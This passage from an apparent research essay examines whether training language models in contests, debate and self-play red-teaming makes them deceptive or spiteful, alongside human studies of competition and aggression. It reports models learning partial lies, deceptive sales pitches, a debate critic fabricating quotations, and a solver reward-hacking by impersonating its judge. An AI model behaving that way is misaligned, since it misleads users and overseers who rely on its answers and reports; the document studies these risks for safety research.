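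Low Hanabi scores can also have causes unrelated to hostility, such as overlong answers. When the researchers removed the usual training penalty for long answers, the Tic-Tac-Toe model's Mini Hanabi score fell from 50.5 to 38.2, and the share of games it lost by writing too much rose from 9.6 to 20.4 per cent. A test for hostility would have to check whether the model gave misleading hints.

A cooperative game is also a poor detector of spite, for the same reason as a duel. When both players receive the same reward *R*, an agent with social weight *w* values the result at

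*U* = *R* + *w* × *R* = (1 + *w*) × *R*.

Hanabi players share one score, so an agent with *w* = −0.5 would still try to maximize it, and only an agent with *w* below −1 would try to lose. A model could therefore become moderately spiteful through competitive training and still play Hanabi as well as a friendly one. Testing for this kind of spite requires a game in which the players' payoffs partly conflict.

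How much training carries over may depend more on the kind of opponent than on the kind of game. Yuan and colleagues trained another poker model against a fixed expert instead of a copy of itself. It played poker almost as well as the self-play model but scored zero on all five other games. In *SPIRAL*, poker training against a fixed opponent left the reasoning average at 33.4 per cent, slightly below the untrained model's, while self-play raised it to 43.4.

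### Games that reward lying

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether bad conduct learned in a contest persists outside it. The researchers trained models on hidden-role games, in which one side knows who is who and the other has to work it out. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves secretly kill a player each night, and each day everyone votes on whom to execute. The villagers win if they execute or poison both werewolves. The werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the villagers, so they need to persuade the villagers to execute innocent people.

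The main model, a version of Qwen3-4B already trained to follow instructions, first learned to imitate turns from 292 games won by stronger models. It then learned from wins and losses in Werewolves and two similar games, Undercover and Insider. In each game, it played one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and a much stronger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the opposing side.

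The model's win rate against Gemma in the training games rose from 33 per cent to 57 per cent after imitation and 81 per cent after 180 updates based on wins and losses. In three games it had never practised, the figures were 39, 40 and 54 per cent. The gains in the unfamiliar games are less certain, because the researchers chose the 180-update version for its results on those games, and when they repeated the run, the model won only 38 per cent of them at the same point. Ten runs with a lighter training recipe averaged 46 per cent by the end, still above the imitation stage.

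To test whether the lying carried over, the researchers used AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news, such as a known fault in a product. The percentages in the table are out of all the hidden players' speeches for the games, and out of the 290 assistant conversations for AI-LieDar.

| Behaviour | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
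|---|---|---|---|---|
| In games: accuses a player it knows is innocent | 17 | 22 | 34 | 40 |
| In games: states something it knows is false | 20 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| As assistant: outright falsehood | 62 | 47 | 40 | 31 |
| As assistant: partial lie | 22 | 27 | 39 | 45 |
| As assistant: truthful | 16 | 26 | 21 | 24 |

As training on wins and losses continued, the assistant told fewer outright lies and more partial ones, which conceal the truth or dodge the question. Its truthfulness did not change significantly. The researchers connect this to the games, where the hidden players came to prefer accusations that the record couldn't disprove to false claims that it could. Something about how the model deceives seems to have carried over to a setting with no opponents and no score.

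It isn't clear how strong this evidence is. The untrained model lied the most, and much of the fall in falsehoods came from imitation, before any reward for winning. The largest changes appear at 240 updates, when the model was overfitting. Its win rate in unfamiliar games had dropped from 54 to 45 per cent, and it sometimes talked nonsense. A model whose speech is deteriorating might also dodge more questions, and after this training it failed to act on about 4 per cent of its turns. One language model, GPT-6-Luna, both played the customers and judged the answers, so the figures are useful only for comparing versions with each other.

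The hidden players' gains were also limited to one opponent. At 180 updates, they won 74 per cent of games against Gemma, up from 52 per cent after imitation. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had never faced in training, they won 37.5 per cent both before and after those updates. The players on the majority side, who have to find the liar, improved about as much against Qwen as against Gemma. The model seems to have learned a fairly general way of finding liars but a way of lying that was specific to Gemma.

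In Resistance, one of the unfamiliar games, spies can secretly sabotage missions to win. They sabotaged 64 per cent of their missions after imitation, 98 per cent at 180 updates and 60 per cent at 240. A growing drive to harm the other side should not have weakened with further training. The sabotage rate rose and fell with the model's general skill at unfamiliar games, which fits sabotaging to win better than wanting to harm opponents.

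### Why a lie is not the same as harm

Deceiving someone means giving them a false belief, which need not leave them worse off, as with a surprise party. Harm can also occur without deception, as in a mugging. A general drive to harm is a drive to leave others worse off, whether or not that involves deceiving them.

A lie that benefits one party often harms another, as when a seller hides a faulty zip. Suppose the seller earns 10 from the sale and the buyer loses 30. A seller who gives the buyer's outcome a social weight of *w* values the sale at 10 − 30*w*. A selfish seller (*w* = 0) lies, and so does a spiteful one (*w* < 0). A mildly kind seller with *w* = 0.2 also lies, because the sale is still worth 4 to them. Only a seller with *w* above 1/3 discloses the fault.

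An experimenter could test for spite by removing the seller's commission and deducting 1 point for lying. If the lie takes 30 points from the buyer and the seller gives weight *w* to the buyer's payoff, lying is worth −1 − 30*w* to the seller, which is positive only if *w* is below −1/30. AI-LieDar gives the assistant a reason to conceal, so the assistant's partial lies are as consistent with selfishness or obedience to the role as with ill will.

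The werewolves' accusations are closer to harm, because an innocent player who is voted out loses something in the game. But the werewolf gains from that loss, and accusing others is one of the few moves its role allows. The study measured false accusations only inside the games, so it can't show whether the model would accuse an innocent colleague when it had nothing to gain.

### When the audience pays

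In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to compete for an audience. In the sales version, models wrote pitches for a product, simulated customers chose between them, and training favoured the winning pitches. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent. The models became more deceptive even when they were instructed to stay truthful.

Two sellers competing for one customer are playing a zero-sum game, since a sale for one is a lost sale for the other. Yet the harm fell on the customer, not the rival seller. A seller had no way to damage the other's pitch and could win only by appealing more to the customer, either by describing the product well or by exaggerating.

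Preference training can cause harm even though the model competes with its own earlier answers and can win only through the answers it gives. The winning answer is the one the judge prefers, and a judge who can't check the facts may prefer a false one. A developer who looked only for hostility between the contestants would miss this harm.

It is also weak evidence for a general harm drive, because a seller that cares only about sales will exaggerate whenever exaggeration sells, without wanting the customer to be worse off. Stronger evidence would be a seller steering a customer towards a worse product at no profit to itself.

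### Narrow training that spreads

The nearest precedent for a general drive comes from outside games. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then sometimes said that AIs should rule over humans, or gave dangerous advice, when asked questions unrelated to code. The training examples had mentioned neither subject.

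If hidden flaws in code can have this effect, thousands of rounds of beating opponents might too, by strengthening a broad concept such as "act against the person in front of me". But one of the study's comparisons is evidence against this. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the code was just as flawed, but the bad behaviour did not spread. The difference seems to lie in what the act implies, since capturing a bishop does not betray an opponent the way slipping a security hole into someone's program betrays that person.

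Research from 2026 also found that the spread is greater in situations that more closely resemble the training data. A model trained on contests would therefore be more likely to cause trouble in a negotiation or an argument than when asked for a recipe. Testers could get a reassuring result by choosing situations too unlike the contests, or an alarming one by choosing situations that are effectively contests.

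### Whether the rules of a game give permission

*Inoculation prompting* applies the lesson of the security class to training. The developer adds a line to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes that line when training ends. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model still wrote in capitals but answered in English.

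The invented model of the duellist shows why this could work. In standard reinforcement learning, a rewarded strike raises each weight in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of striking, so the agent learns little from an action it was already likely to take. If a line in the prompt tells the duellist to strike, and this alone raises *p* to 0.982, then 1 − *p* is 0.018. Each rewarded strike then moves the harm signal's weight about 28 times less than it would at the start of ordinary training, when 1 − *p* is 0.5. When the developer removes the line, the duellist loses most of its tendency to strike.

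The rules of a game might act as such a line. A player in Werewolves knows that werewolves pretend to be villagers, so a model that lies in that role is playing the game as intended. Training it to play that role would then be less likely to make it lie in general. If this is right, stating the rules clearly would be an easy safeguard, and most of the training described in this section already includes it.

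By the same reasoning, though, permission protects only to the extent that it brings out the behaviour before training. In the hidden-role study, the players knew the rules, yet after imitation only 22 per cent of hidden players' speeches framed an innocent. Reward then raised the figure to 34 and later 40 per cent, so the players still had plenty to learn from it. The rules of Werewolves set out who wins but include no instruction to accuse a particular neighbour without evidence. The rise in partial lies outside the games also suggests that any protection was incomplete, although He and colleagues didn't train a model without the rules for comparison.

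*Moloch's Bargain* describes the opposite case, in which the instructions forbid deception but the reward favours it. This training reinforces ignoring instructions as well as deceiving customers, which may be worse than reinforcing lies in a game where everyone expects them.

Permission could also produce a context-bound strategy with a very common trigger. A model that learned "anything goes in a game" might be harmless in ordinary work but ruthless whenever a prompt describes the work as a game, as prompts for business simulations and military exercises often do.

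A developer could test whether permission to deceive in a game makes a model less likely to lie elsewhere by training three copies of a model on the same hidden-role games with the same rewards. The first copy's prompts would state that deceiving opponents is part of the game, the second's would give only the legal moves and the winning condition, and the third's would ask players to be honest. If permission has this effect, the first copy should lie least in AI-LieDar afterwards and the third most.

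### Selfishness is enough to end cooperation

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (November 2025) found that training can make language models less cooperative without any reward for beating anyone. The researchers trained models on social dilemmas such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and rewarded each model with its own payoff. Models that had started out inclined to cooperate became opportunists, and they could exploit even advanced commercial models. A drop in cooperation after competitive training is therefore not necessarily caused by the competition.

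That reward gives a model no credit for hurting the other player. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 3, and the other player's fall from 3 to 0 is a side effect. The researchers also made the models cooperative and hard to exploit without changing the payoffs, by using a training method that takes into account how a model's moves affect what the other player learns.

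An experiment on competitive training therefore needs to compare the model trained to win with both the untrained model and a copy trained on the same games to earn points for itself. If both trained copies stop cooperating, self-interest explains the change. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor test for spite, because selfish and spiteful players both defect. The earlier choice between 3 points each and 2 points for oneself with none for the other separates them, since the copy trained for its own points should choose 3 points each. If the copy trained to win chooses the 2 points in a setting that doesn't look like a contest, it has given up a point to leave someone else with nothing.

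## Debate and automated red-teaming as training for safety

Researchers also train language models against each other to make them safer. In *debate*, two copies of a model argue before a judge, and training rewards the one the judge believes. In *automated red-teaming*, training rewards one model for getting another to produce unsafe output and the other for resisting. Both methods teach a model to defeat another, which might produce spite, but giving them up could make AI systems less safe in other ways.

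### Why honesty should win a debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training agents by debate for questions that people can't judge unaided. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The agents learn this zero-sum game by self-play. After training, an agent can state its answer without a debate.

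The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to 1,024 and gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob can point to it. Alice then has to split that half in two, and Bob again points to a wrong count. After ten splits one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice's total is right, Bob cannot win.

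Irving and colleagues hope that, if lying is harder in general, both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium. The rules let both agents give the same answer, so neither has to lie. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a formal version. In this version, the debater with the correct answer always expects the larger payoff if the question has a suitable checking procedure.

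Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. It recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time. The players chose pixels by search, without any training, so the result shows that honesty can be the better strategy but not what habits a trained debater would have.

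### What a critic gains

A debater can win by exposing a false claim or by making a true claim look false. Only the first works in the prime-counting debate, because the judge can check the last step. Most judges can sometimes be fooled, so the second can also work on them.

In one version of debate, a solver proposes an answer and a critic comments on it. If the judge accepts the answer, the solver gets 1 and the critic gets 0, and if the judge rejects it, the rewards are reversed. Suppose a true objection to a wrong answer persuades the judge 90 per cent of the time, and a false objection to a right answer does so 30 per cent of the time. The judge accepts any answer the critic confirms.

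The solver's expected reward is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one, so it learns to answer correctly. The critic's expected reward is 0.3 for falsely objecting to a right answer and 0 for confirming it, so it learns to make false objections. The game therefore makes the solver more truthful and the critic less truthful, and a single network that plays both roles learns both behaviors. If false objections become as persuasive as true ones, the solver's expected reward is the same whether it is right or wrong, so the game no longer trains it to answer correctly.

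When a critic wins with a false objection, the solver it beats is a copy of itself with nothing at stake. The judge is left believing something false, much as customers were when models competed to sell them products. If debate training has a bad effect, it seems more likely to teach models to mislead whoever decides the outcome than to make them want rivals to suffer.

### Debaters trained by self-play

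In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small language model to debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. Unlike in the 2018 proposal, one debater always had to defend a plausible wrong answer, while the other defended the right one.

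Self-play training raised the model's win rate against its other versions from 31 to 67 per cent, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. For comparison, the researchers trained a *consultant*, which argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. The consultant also became more persuasive, but the judge did not become more accurate.

Attacking the other side seems to have mattered little. Averaged over the versions of the model, the judge was right 77 per cent of the time after debates and 75 per cent of the time after reading two consultants who had argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Judgments were just as accurate when debates ended before anyone could reply. The fully trained debater did, however, quote almost twice as many words from the story as it had before self-play. On the shaping account, training in this experiment probably reinforced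 mostly finding good quotations, and very little making a rival look wrong.

In their main results, Arnesen and colleagues' only test of whether the training carries over is a change of judge. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which had no special training, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51. This suggests that the debaters learned arguments that work on judges in general, but the test was still a debate, so it doesn't show how the training affects behavior in other settings.

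### A critic told to be honest

The newest large experiment is less reassuring about the critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the answers and stayed fixed during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, because debate is meant for tasks without an answer key.

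Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge, which is known as *reward hacking*. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of its answers included comments written as if they came from the judge. When training was 60 per cent complete, almost all of them did.

Training a critic alongside the solver kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when the answer key supplied the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider the critic's 2-point gain less important than accuracy staying near its peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

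The critic's default instructions called it an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by late in training it rarely conceded anything and had learned to point out skipped steps and quibble over the wording of problems. Training led to the same behaviour when the instructions instead asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

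In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. This is close to the invented example in which the solver earns the same reward for right and wrong answers. The researchers then limited critiques to 50–150 words, which kept the game balanced. They think training by debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some such way. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

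These results don't show a drive to harm, because the critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. A critic that sought only to raise its own reward would learn the same tricks as one that sought to lower the solver's. The results do show that an instruction to be honest gave little protection when the reward favoured something else.

One of their findings suggests that such tricks could spread quite easily. Skill at persuading the judge carried over to unseen problems better than skill at maths did. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. In the invented model of the duellist, a signal present in every contest gained the most influence for the same reason. But the unseen problems were still maths problems with the same judge, so the result is weak evidence on whether the critic would mislead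 someone outside a debate.

Kenton and colleagues leave effects on scheming and deception to future work. A simple test would be to ask the trained network to review a colleague's correct report, without mentioning a judge or score, and count the flaws it invents. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) proposes using several judges and describes keeping the judges from being exploited as an open challenge.

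### Provers and estimators

In a *prover-verifier game*, one model makes claims and a weaker or more trusted one checks them. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested a related game in which only one side benefits from the other's mistakes. The *prover* breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the *estimator* gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then chooses which to examine further, ideally one the estimator has badly misjudged.

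The estimator's reward for each claim is

−(*y* − *p*)²,

where *p* is its stated probability and *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If a claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true, stating 0.7 loses 0.21 on average and stating 1 loses 0.30. The honest probability is always the best answer, and the estimator has nothing to gain from making the prover look bad. The prover does gain from the estimator's errors, so a worry about spite would apply to the prover alone.

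In practice, the training failed. The agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game-theoretic equilibrium and the behaviour that training finds, and they don't think lack of scale was the only cause. It is hard to be sure of this, because their model had about a billion parameters and they updated the prover only once every 5 rounds, for at most 100 rounds. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training will produce honest agents just because the game has an honest equilibrium in theory.

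### Attackers and defenders

In traditional red-teaming, researchers look for requests that make a finished model misbehave, then train the model to handle them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, turned this into a continuous game in which one language model plays both sides. It writes a request as the attacker and answers it as the defender, and other models judge the result. The defender scores if the answer is safe, and the attacker scores if it is harmful. Some requests are harmless, and the attacker scores if the defender refuses those, so the defender cannot win by refusing everything.

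Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches equilibrium, the defender answers every request safely, according to the judging model. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores 0. If some request led to an unsafe answer, which scores below 0, the attacker could do best by always sending that request. The defender could then improve its score by refusing, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The guarantee covers only the model's behavior as the defender, not as the attacker.

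Real training doesn't reach an exact equilibrium, but Liu and colleagues still got good results when they trained five models with self-play and tested them on 14 safety benchmarks. Among models that had already had ordinary safety training, self-play cut the success rate of attacks by 95 per cent in the best case. It also produced attacks that were 17.8 per cent more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Models that only practised defending against a fixed set of attacks were less robust.

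The researchers did consider side effects on usefulness. Training on the game's rewards alone produced models that rarely refused harmless requests, but it could make them worse at open-ended conversation. Adding ordinary conversational training preserved their conversational ability and general reasoning. A model could do well on both and still have become more willing to harm another agent, because neither involves a partner it could harm.

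### One network or two

The worry about this method is that the model that developers want to be safe has earned reward thousands of times for making another model fail. There are three replies, and they don't apply equally to red-teaming and debate.

Developers can discard the attacker only if it is a separate network. Discarding it works well because the network people use has then never been rewarded for causing harm. Liu and colleagues put both roles in one network partly for efficiency, but their proof concerns two policies and would also hold for two networks. A separate attacker could also keep adapting to a changing defender, which seems to be why the attacks were varied. The main disadvantage is the extra computing required. Kenton and colleagues note that giving debaters separate networks would double the memory needed, though it would also stop the two roles interfering with each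 other's learning.

Each player also receives instructions for its role, so the network may learn to attack only when instructed to. Research on inoculation prompting gives some support for this, since asking for a behaviour during training can keep it from spreading. The "Honest Broker" instructions instead forbade what the reward encouraged, as did the instructions to the competing sellers. If the inoculation result applies here, training with the more adversarial prompt should produce a safer network, even though both prompts led to the same conduct in debates.

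In red-teaming, the defender's reward also works in the opposite direction from the attacker's. In the invented model of the duellist, playing attacker would strengthen the harm signal and playing defender would weaken it. If each role has its own label, as strong as the harm signal, and the roles are otherwise mirror images, the changes to the harm signal cancel out and its weight stays at 0. The attacker label's weight rises to 4 and the defender label's falls to −4.

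| Setting | Chance of a harmful act |
|---|---|
| Labelled as attacker | 98% |
| Labelled as defender | 2% |
| No label | 50%, as before training |

The result is a context-bound strategy, in which training has tied harm to one role and changed nothing else. If only the attacker has a label, the outcome is better still, because the harm signal's own weight becomes negative and the network behaves in new settings as it does when defending. Real networks may not separate the roles so neatly, and a single network could still attack skillfully if someone gave it the right prompt.

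Debate has no such counterweight. The critic's reward encourages misleading the judge whenever that is easier than finding a real flaw, and the solver's reward doesn't discourage it, because the solver also benefits when the judge holds a false belief in its favour. If the network represents misleading someone as the same act in both roles, the invented model would therefore predict more spread from debate than from red-teaming.

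### Whether to keep these contests

The Center on Long-Term Risk advises replacing zero-sum games but exempts debate. The case for that exemption is stronger than it was in 2023, because there is now evidence of what happens without the opponent. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver that trained alone learned to impersonate its judge. The same paper cites 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment. Removing the opponent to avoid one kind of bad generalisation could therefore encourage another.

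It is less clear how much of the contest has to stay. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues tried letting debaters draw and using a critic that didn't learn, and neither did better than having no critic. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver. But they also report a 2026 finding by Gould and colleagues that optimising the critic added little in tests that imitated training by picking the best of many outputs. If Gould and colleagues are right, a developer could use an ordinary model as the critic and never reward any network for defeating another, which would make the exemption unnecessary.

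For now the exemption seems reasonable, mainly because researchers have measured the harm from reward hacking, while the harm from spite in debaters is still a conjecture. But developers can keep the contest without putting the critic or the attacker in the network they release. When memory allows, training that role in a separate network loses very little of the safety benefit, as far as these experiments show, and removes most of the concern about spite. When memory is too limited for that, developers should at least test the released network for the critic's habits, since good answers from the solver can hide them.

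## Human evidence on competing and later aggression

Researchers have rarely tested how an AI system trained to win treats others after the contest ends. They have studied how people treat others after competing, using paid tasks, video games, sport and a summer camp.

Psychologists define *aggression* as behaviour intended to harm someone. Unlike sabotage under rank-based pay, aggression after a contest can't help a person win it. It is most informative about a general drive to harm when the aggressor gains nothing and the target was never a rival.

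### Forty-five designs for one question

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Every design had a competitive version and a control version, with real payments and no deception. Huber and colleagues then ran all 45 experiments, randomly assigning 18,123 people to a design and a version, with about 400 people per design.

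Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by 0.09 standard deviations (*Cohen's d* = −0.09). Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If behaviour in both groups follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave better than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 48 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect.

Results varied across the designs much more than chance would explain. By the project's strict standard, competition made behaviour worse in four designs and better in one. Huber and colleagues calculate that one of these designs, picked at random, could plausibly produce any result from −0.48 to 0.31, which is a good reason for caution about any single experiment in this area. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly also showed no clear effect.

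Only some of the designs could detect harm that outlasts the contest. In 26 of the 45, the moral choice affected the chance of winning. In one of these 26, people solved puzzles, reported their own scores and earned 10 pence per reported answer. Competitors got another 70 pence if they reported more answers than a randomly chosen rival. Lying therefore paid competitors more, so extra lying would show only that people respond to money.

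In the other 19, it didn't. For example, one team had people position sliders on a screen. In the competitive version, the best of 25 people won £10. Everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity, and this choice didn't affect who won the prize.

Another of the 19 designs comes close to testing for spite. Groups of four spent five minutes turning words into numbers, and competitors received symbolic medals for their rank. Each person then got 100 tokens, worth 75 pence, and could pay one token to raise or lower another member's holding by up to 30. Lowering someone's holding by 30 is worth −1 − 30*w* to a person with social weight *w*, so only people with *w* below −1/30 would do it. People with *w* above 1/30 would raise it by 30, and a selfish person would do neither.

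The team measured the average transfer, so a lower figure could reflect less kindness or more harm. Suppose half the people in the control version give 30 tokens and the rest do nothing, for an average of 15. If competitors average 9, the share of givers may have dropped from 50 to 30 per cent. Or half may still give 30 tokens while another 20 per cent take 30 away, and only this second change would be spite.

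Huber and colleagues found no clear sign that the results depended on whether moral choices affected winning. If people had behaved worse only to win, the effect should have vanished in the 19 designs where moral choices could not help them win. But the comparison had little statistical power, so the results are consistent with either a small carry-over from competing or none.

A few experiments have directly measured cooperation after a contest. In *The Flipside of Comparative Payment Schemes* (2016), Thomas Buser and Anna Dreber had people do a simple task and then play a game in which they could keep money or put it in a pool that benefited everyone. People who had competed for a winner-takes-all prize contributed less than people who had earned a fixed rate. So did people whose prize was awarded by lottery. A lottery gives no practice at beating others, so the unequal prize seems to have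 mattered more than the rivalry. People may also have contributed less out of selfishness rather than a wish to harm others.

### Racing games and hot sauce

Some video game experiments are a closer parallel to the warehouse because they measure harm to a stranger. In *The Effect of Video Game Competition and Violence on Aggressive Behavior*, Adachi and Willoughby (2011) wanted to separate the effects of competition and violence, since violent games tend to be more competitive than other games.

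Sixty students each played one of four games for 12 minutes, then took part in what they believed was an unrelated study of food preferences. Each had to prepare a cup of hot sauce for a fictitious participant, who was supposedly going to drink all of it and whose questionnaire showed a dislike of spicy food. The students chose one of four sauces and decided how much to pour. Their scores combined the heat and the amount, on a scale where the average is zero.

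| Game | Competitiveness (1–7) | Violence (1–7) | Change in heart rate (beats per minute) | Hot sauce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mortal Kombat vs. DC Universe* (fighting) | 6.13 | 5.20 | +11.5 | 0.90 |
| *Fuel* (racing) | 5.40 | 1.33 | +2.0 | 0.79 |
| *Left 4 Dead 2* (shooting zombies) | 3.10 | 5.87 | −1.5 | −0.78 |
| *Marble Blast Ultra* (rolling a marble through mazes) | 1.40 | 1.07 | +0.8 | −0.91 |

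The two most competitive games led to hotter and larger servings, and violence made no visible difference. In a separate experiment with 42 students, the violent game *Conan* and the racing game *Fuel* led to almost identical scores. The players rated the two games as equally competitive.

This result looks like aggression spreading beyond the competition. The students had raced or fought computer characters, but the person they believed would drink the sauce had never been their rival, and they gained nothing by hurting that person.

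The effect is suspiciously large, however. The choice of game accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in scores that gender and gaming experience left unexplained, whereas an effect of −0.09, the average in the project by Huber and colleagues, accounts for about 0.2 per cent. Only 15 students played each game, and experiments that small tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Adachi also ran the sessions himself, so he presumably knew which game each student had played.

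The cause of the effect is also uncertain. Adachi and Willoughby suggest that physical arousal may carry over from a competitive game into later behaviour. But *Mortal Kombat* raised heart rates by more than 11 beats a minute and *Fuel* by only 2, while the sauce scores were nearly the same. If arousal is the cause, the effect should fade quickly. The students prepared the sauce two or three minutes after they stopped playing, and earlier research had found that the effect of violent games lasts 5 to 10 minutes.

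*Is It Only the Violence?*, a later and larger experiment, supports the main finding. Its 408 participants played a violent or non-violent game that was either easy or hard. They competed against another player and won, competed and lost, or didn't compete. Aggression rose only after competitive games. Violence and difficulty had no significant effect. Whether players won or lost also made no significant difference, so frustration at losing doesn't seem to explain the increase.

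Other researchers find an effect of violence. In *The Effect of Online Violent Video Games on Levels of Aggression*, a violent game raised aggression more than a neutral one, even after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, enjoyment and pace. They acknowledge that the games may have differed in other ways, and competitiveness could be one of them. An effect of violence also wouldn't rule out an effect of competition.

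Competition also changes how people behave within a game. Adachi and Willoughby describe a 1995 experiment by Anderson and Morrow in which pairs took turns at *Super Mario Brothers*. In some pairs, each player tried to get further than the other, while in the rest, the two tried to get as far as they could together. The competitors killed more of the game's creatures, although killing them did their partners no harm. They may just have thought that killing creatures would get them further.

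### When the test is another contest

Researchers disagree about how to measure aggression, which matters for testing AI systems. According to Adachi and Willoughby, the most common measure in research on violent games is the modified Taylor competitive reaction time test. Participants believe they are racing someone to press a button, and the winner of each round chooses the volume and length of a noise blast that the loser will hear.

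Adachi and Willoughby object that a loud blast might slow the opponent down in the next round, so someone who only wants to win has a reason to choose one. The test is also a contest, so a person who is aggressive only in contests would look aggressive in general. An AI developer would make the same mistake by training an agent in duels and then measuring its hostility in a different duel.

They also cite Ferguson and Rueda, who found that scores on this test were unrelated to people's self-reported aggressiveness, domestic violence or violent crime. The hot sauce test avoids the first two problems because choosing a hotter sauce gives no competitive advantage. The evidence that it measures aggression is thin, though. Scores correlated at 0.32 with an aggression questionnaire, but only 26 students filled it in and the result wasn't statistically significant. When Adachi and Willoughby wrote,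 no study had compared the hot sauce test with aggression outside the laboratory.

### Years of competitive play

A 12-minute game is a poor parallel to training that lasts millions of matches. Studies that follow people for several years come closer, though researchers can't assign people to a competitive childhood.

Adachi's *Demolishing the Competition* (2015) describes a study, first published with Willoughby in 2013, of 1,492 Ontario pupils who answered questionnaires each year from grade 9 to grade 12. Pupils who played sports and racing video games reported slightly more aggression the next year, after accounting for their earlier aggression, but those who played puzzle and quiz games didn't. Playing cards for money and betting on sport also predicted later aggression, while entering charity draws didn't. The results were the same whether or not pupils also played violent games.

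These links were all tiny. A pupil one standard deviation higher on competitive play or gambling was at most 0.09 standard deviations higher on aggression a year later. Aggressive pupils were also more likely to take up competitive games and gambling, and the links in this direction were about as strong.

This is the problem of self-selection, and adjusting for earlier aggression only partly solves it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each pupil's true aggressiveness never changes. The questionnaire measures it imperfectly, so two years' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Competitive play has no effect on anyone, but aggressive pupils like it more, which gives it a correlation of 0.2 with the aggression score in each year. The standard adjustment then gives a link from play to next year's aggression of

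(0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.2²) = 0.10.

That link is larger than those in the study, even though playing didn't change anyone's aggressiveness. The adjustment fails because one noisy score doesn't capture all of a pupil's lasting aggressiveness, and the pupil's taste in games is related to the part it misses. The same problem can produce a link in the other direction, so finding both links doesn't prove that either is causal.

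A second study in Adachi's thesis followed young adults, who were 19 on average at the start, and found links of 0.04 to 0.11. When he adjusted for gender, drinking, online gambling and other background factors, the links shrank to between 0.03 and 0.06. Sports and racing games had about the same link with aggression as fighting games. All of these figures come from self-reports.

AI developers can avoid self-selection by choosing at random which agents train in contests.

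### Morality in brackets

The idea that people keep competitive behaviour inside the contest comes mainly from research on sport. In the 1980s, the psychologists Brenda Bredemeier and David Shields interviewed athletes and non-athletes about moral dilemmas and found that they reasoned in a more self-centred way about dilemmas in sport than about those in everyday life. Bredemeier and Shields called this *bracketed morality*, meaning that athletes set ordinary moral obligations aside while they play. For example, a footballer may trip a striker without feeling guilty but would never trip a stranger on the stairs. If athletes do return to ordinary morality after the game, this is the human form of a context-bound strategy.

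For *Bracketed Morality Revisited* (2013), Maria Kavussanu and colleagues asked several hundred student athletes how they behaved in sport and at university, rather than how they reasoned about dilemmas. The athletes reported behaving more antisocially towards opponents, and more helpfully towards teammates, than towards other students at university. Both differences fit bracketing. But behaviour in the two settings was also strongly related, so athletes who behaved badly in sport tended to behave badly at university.

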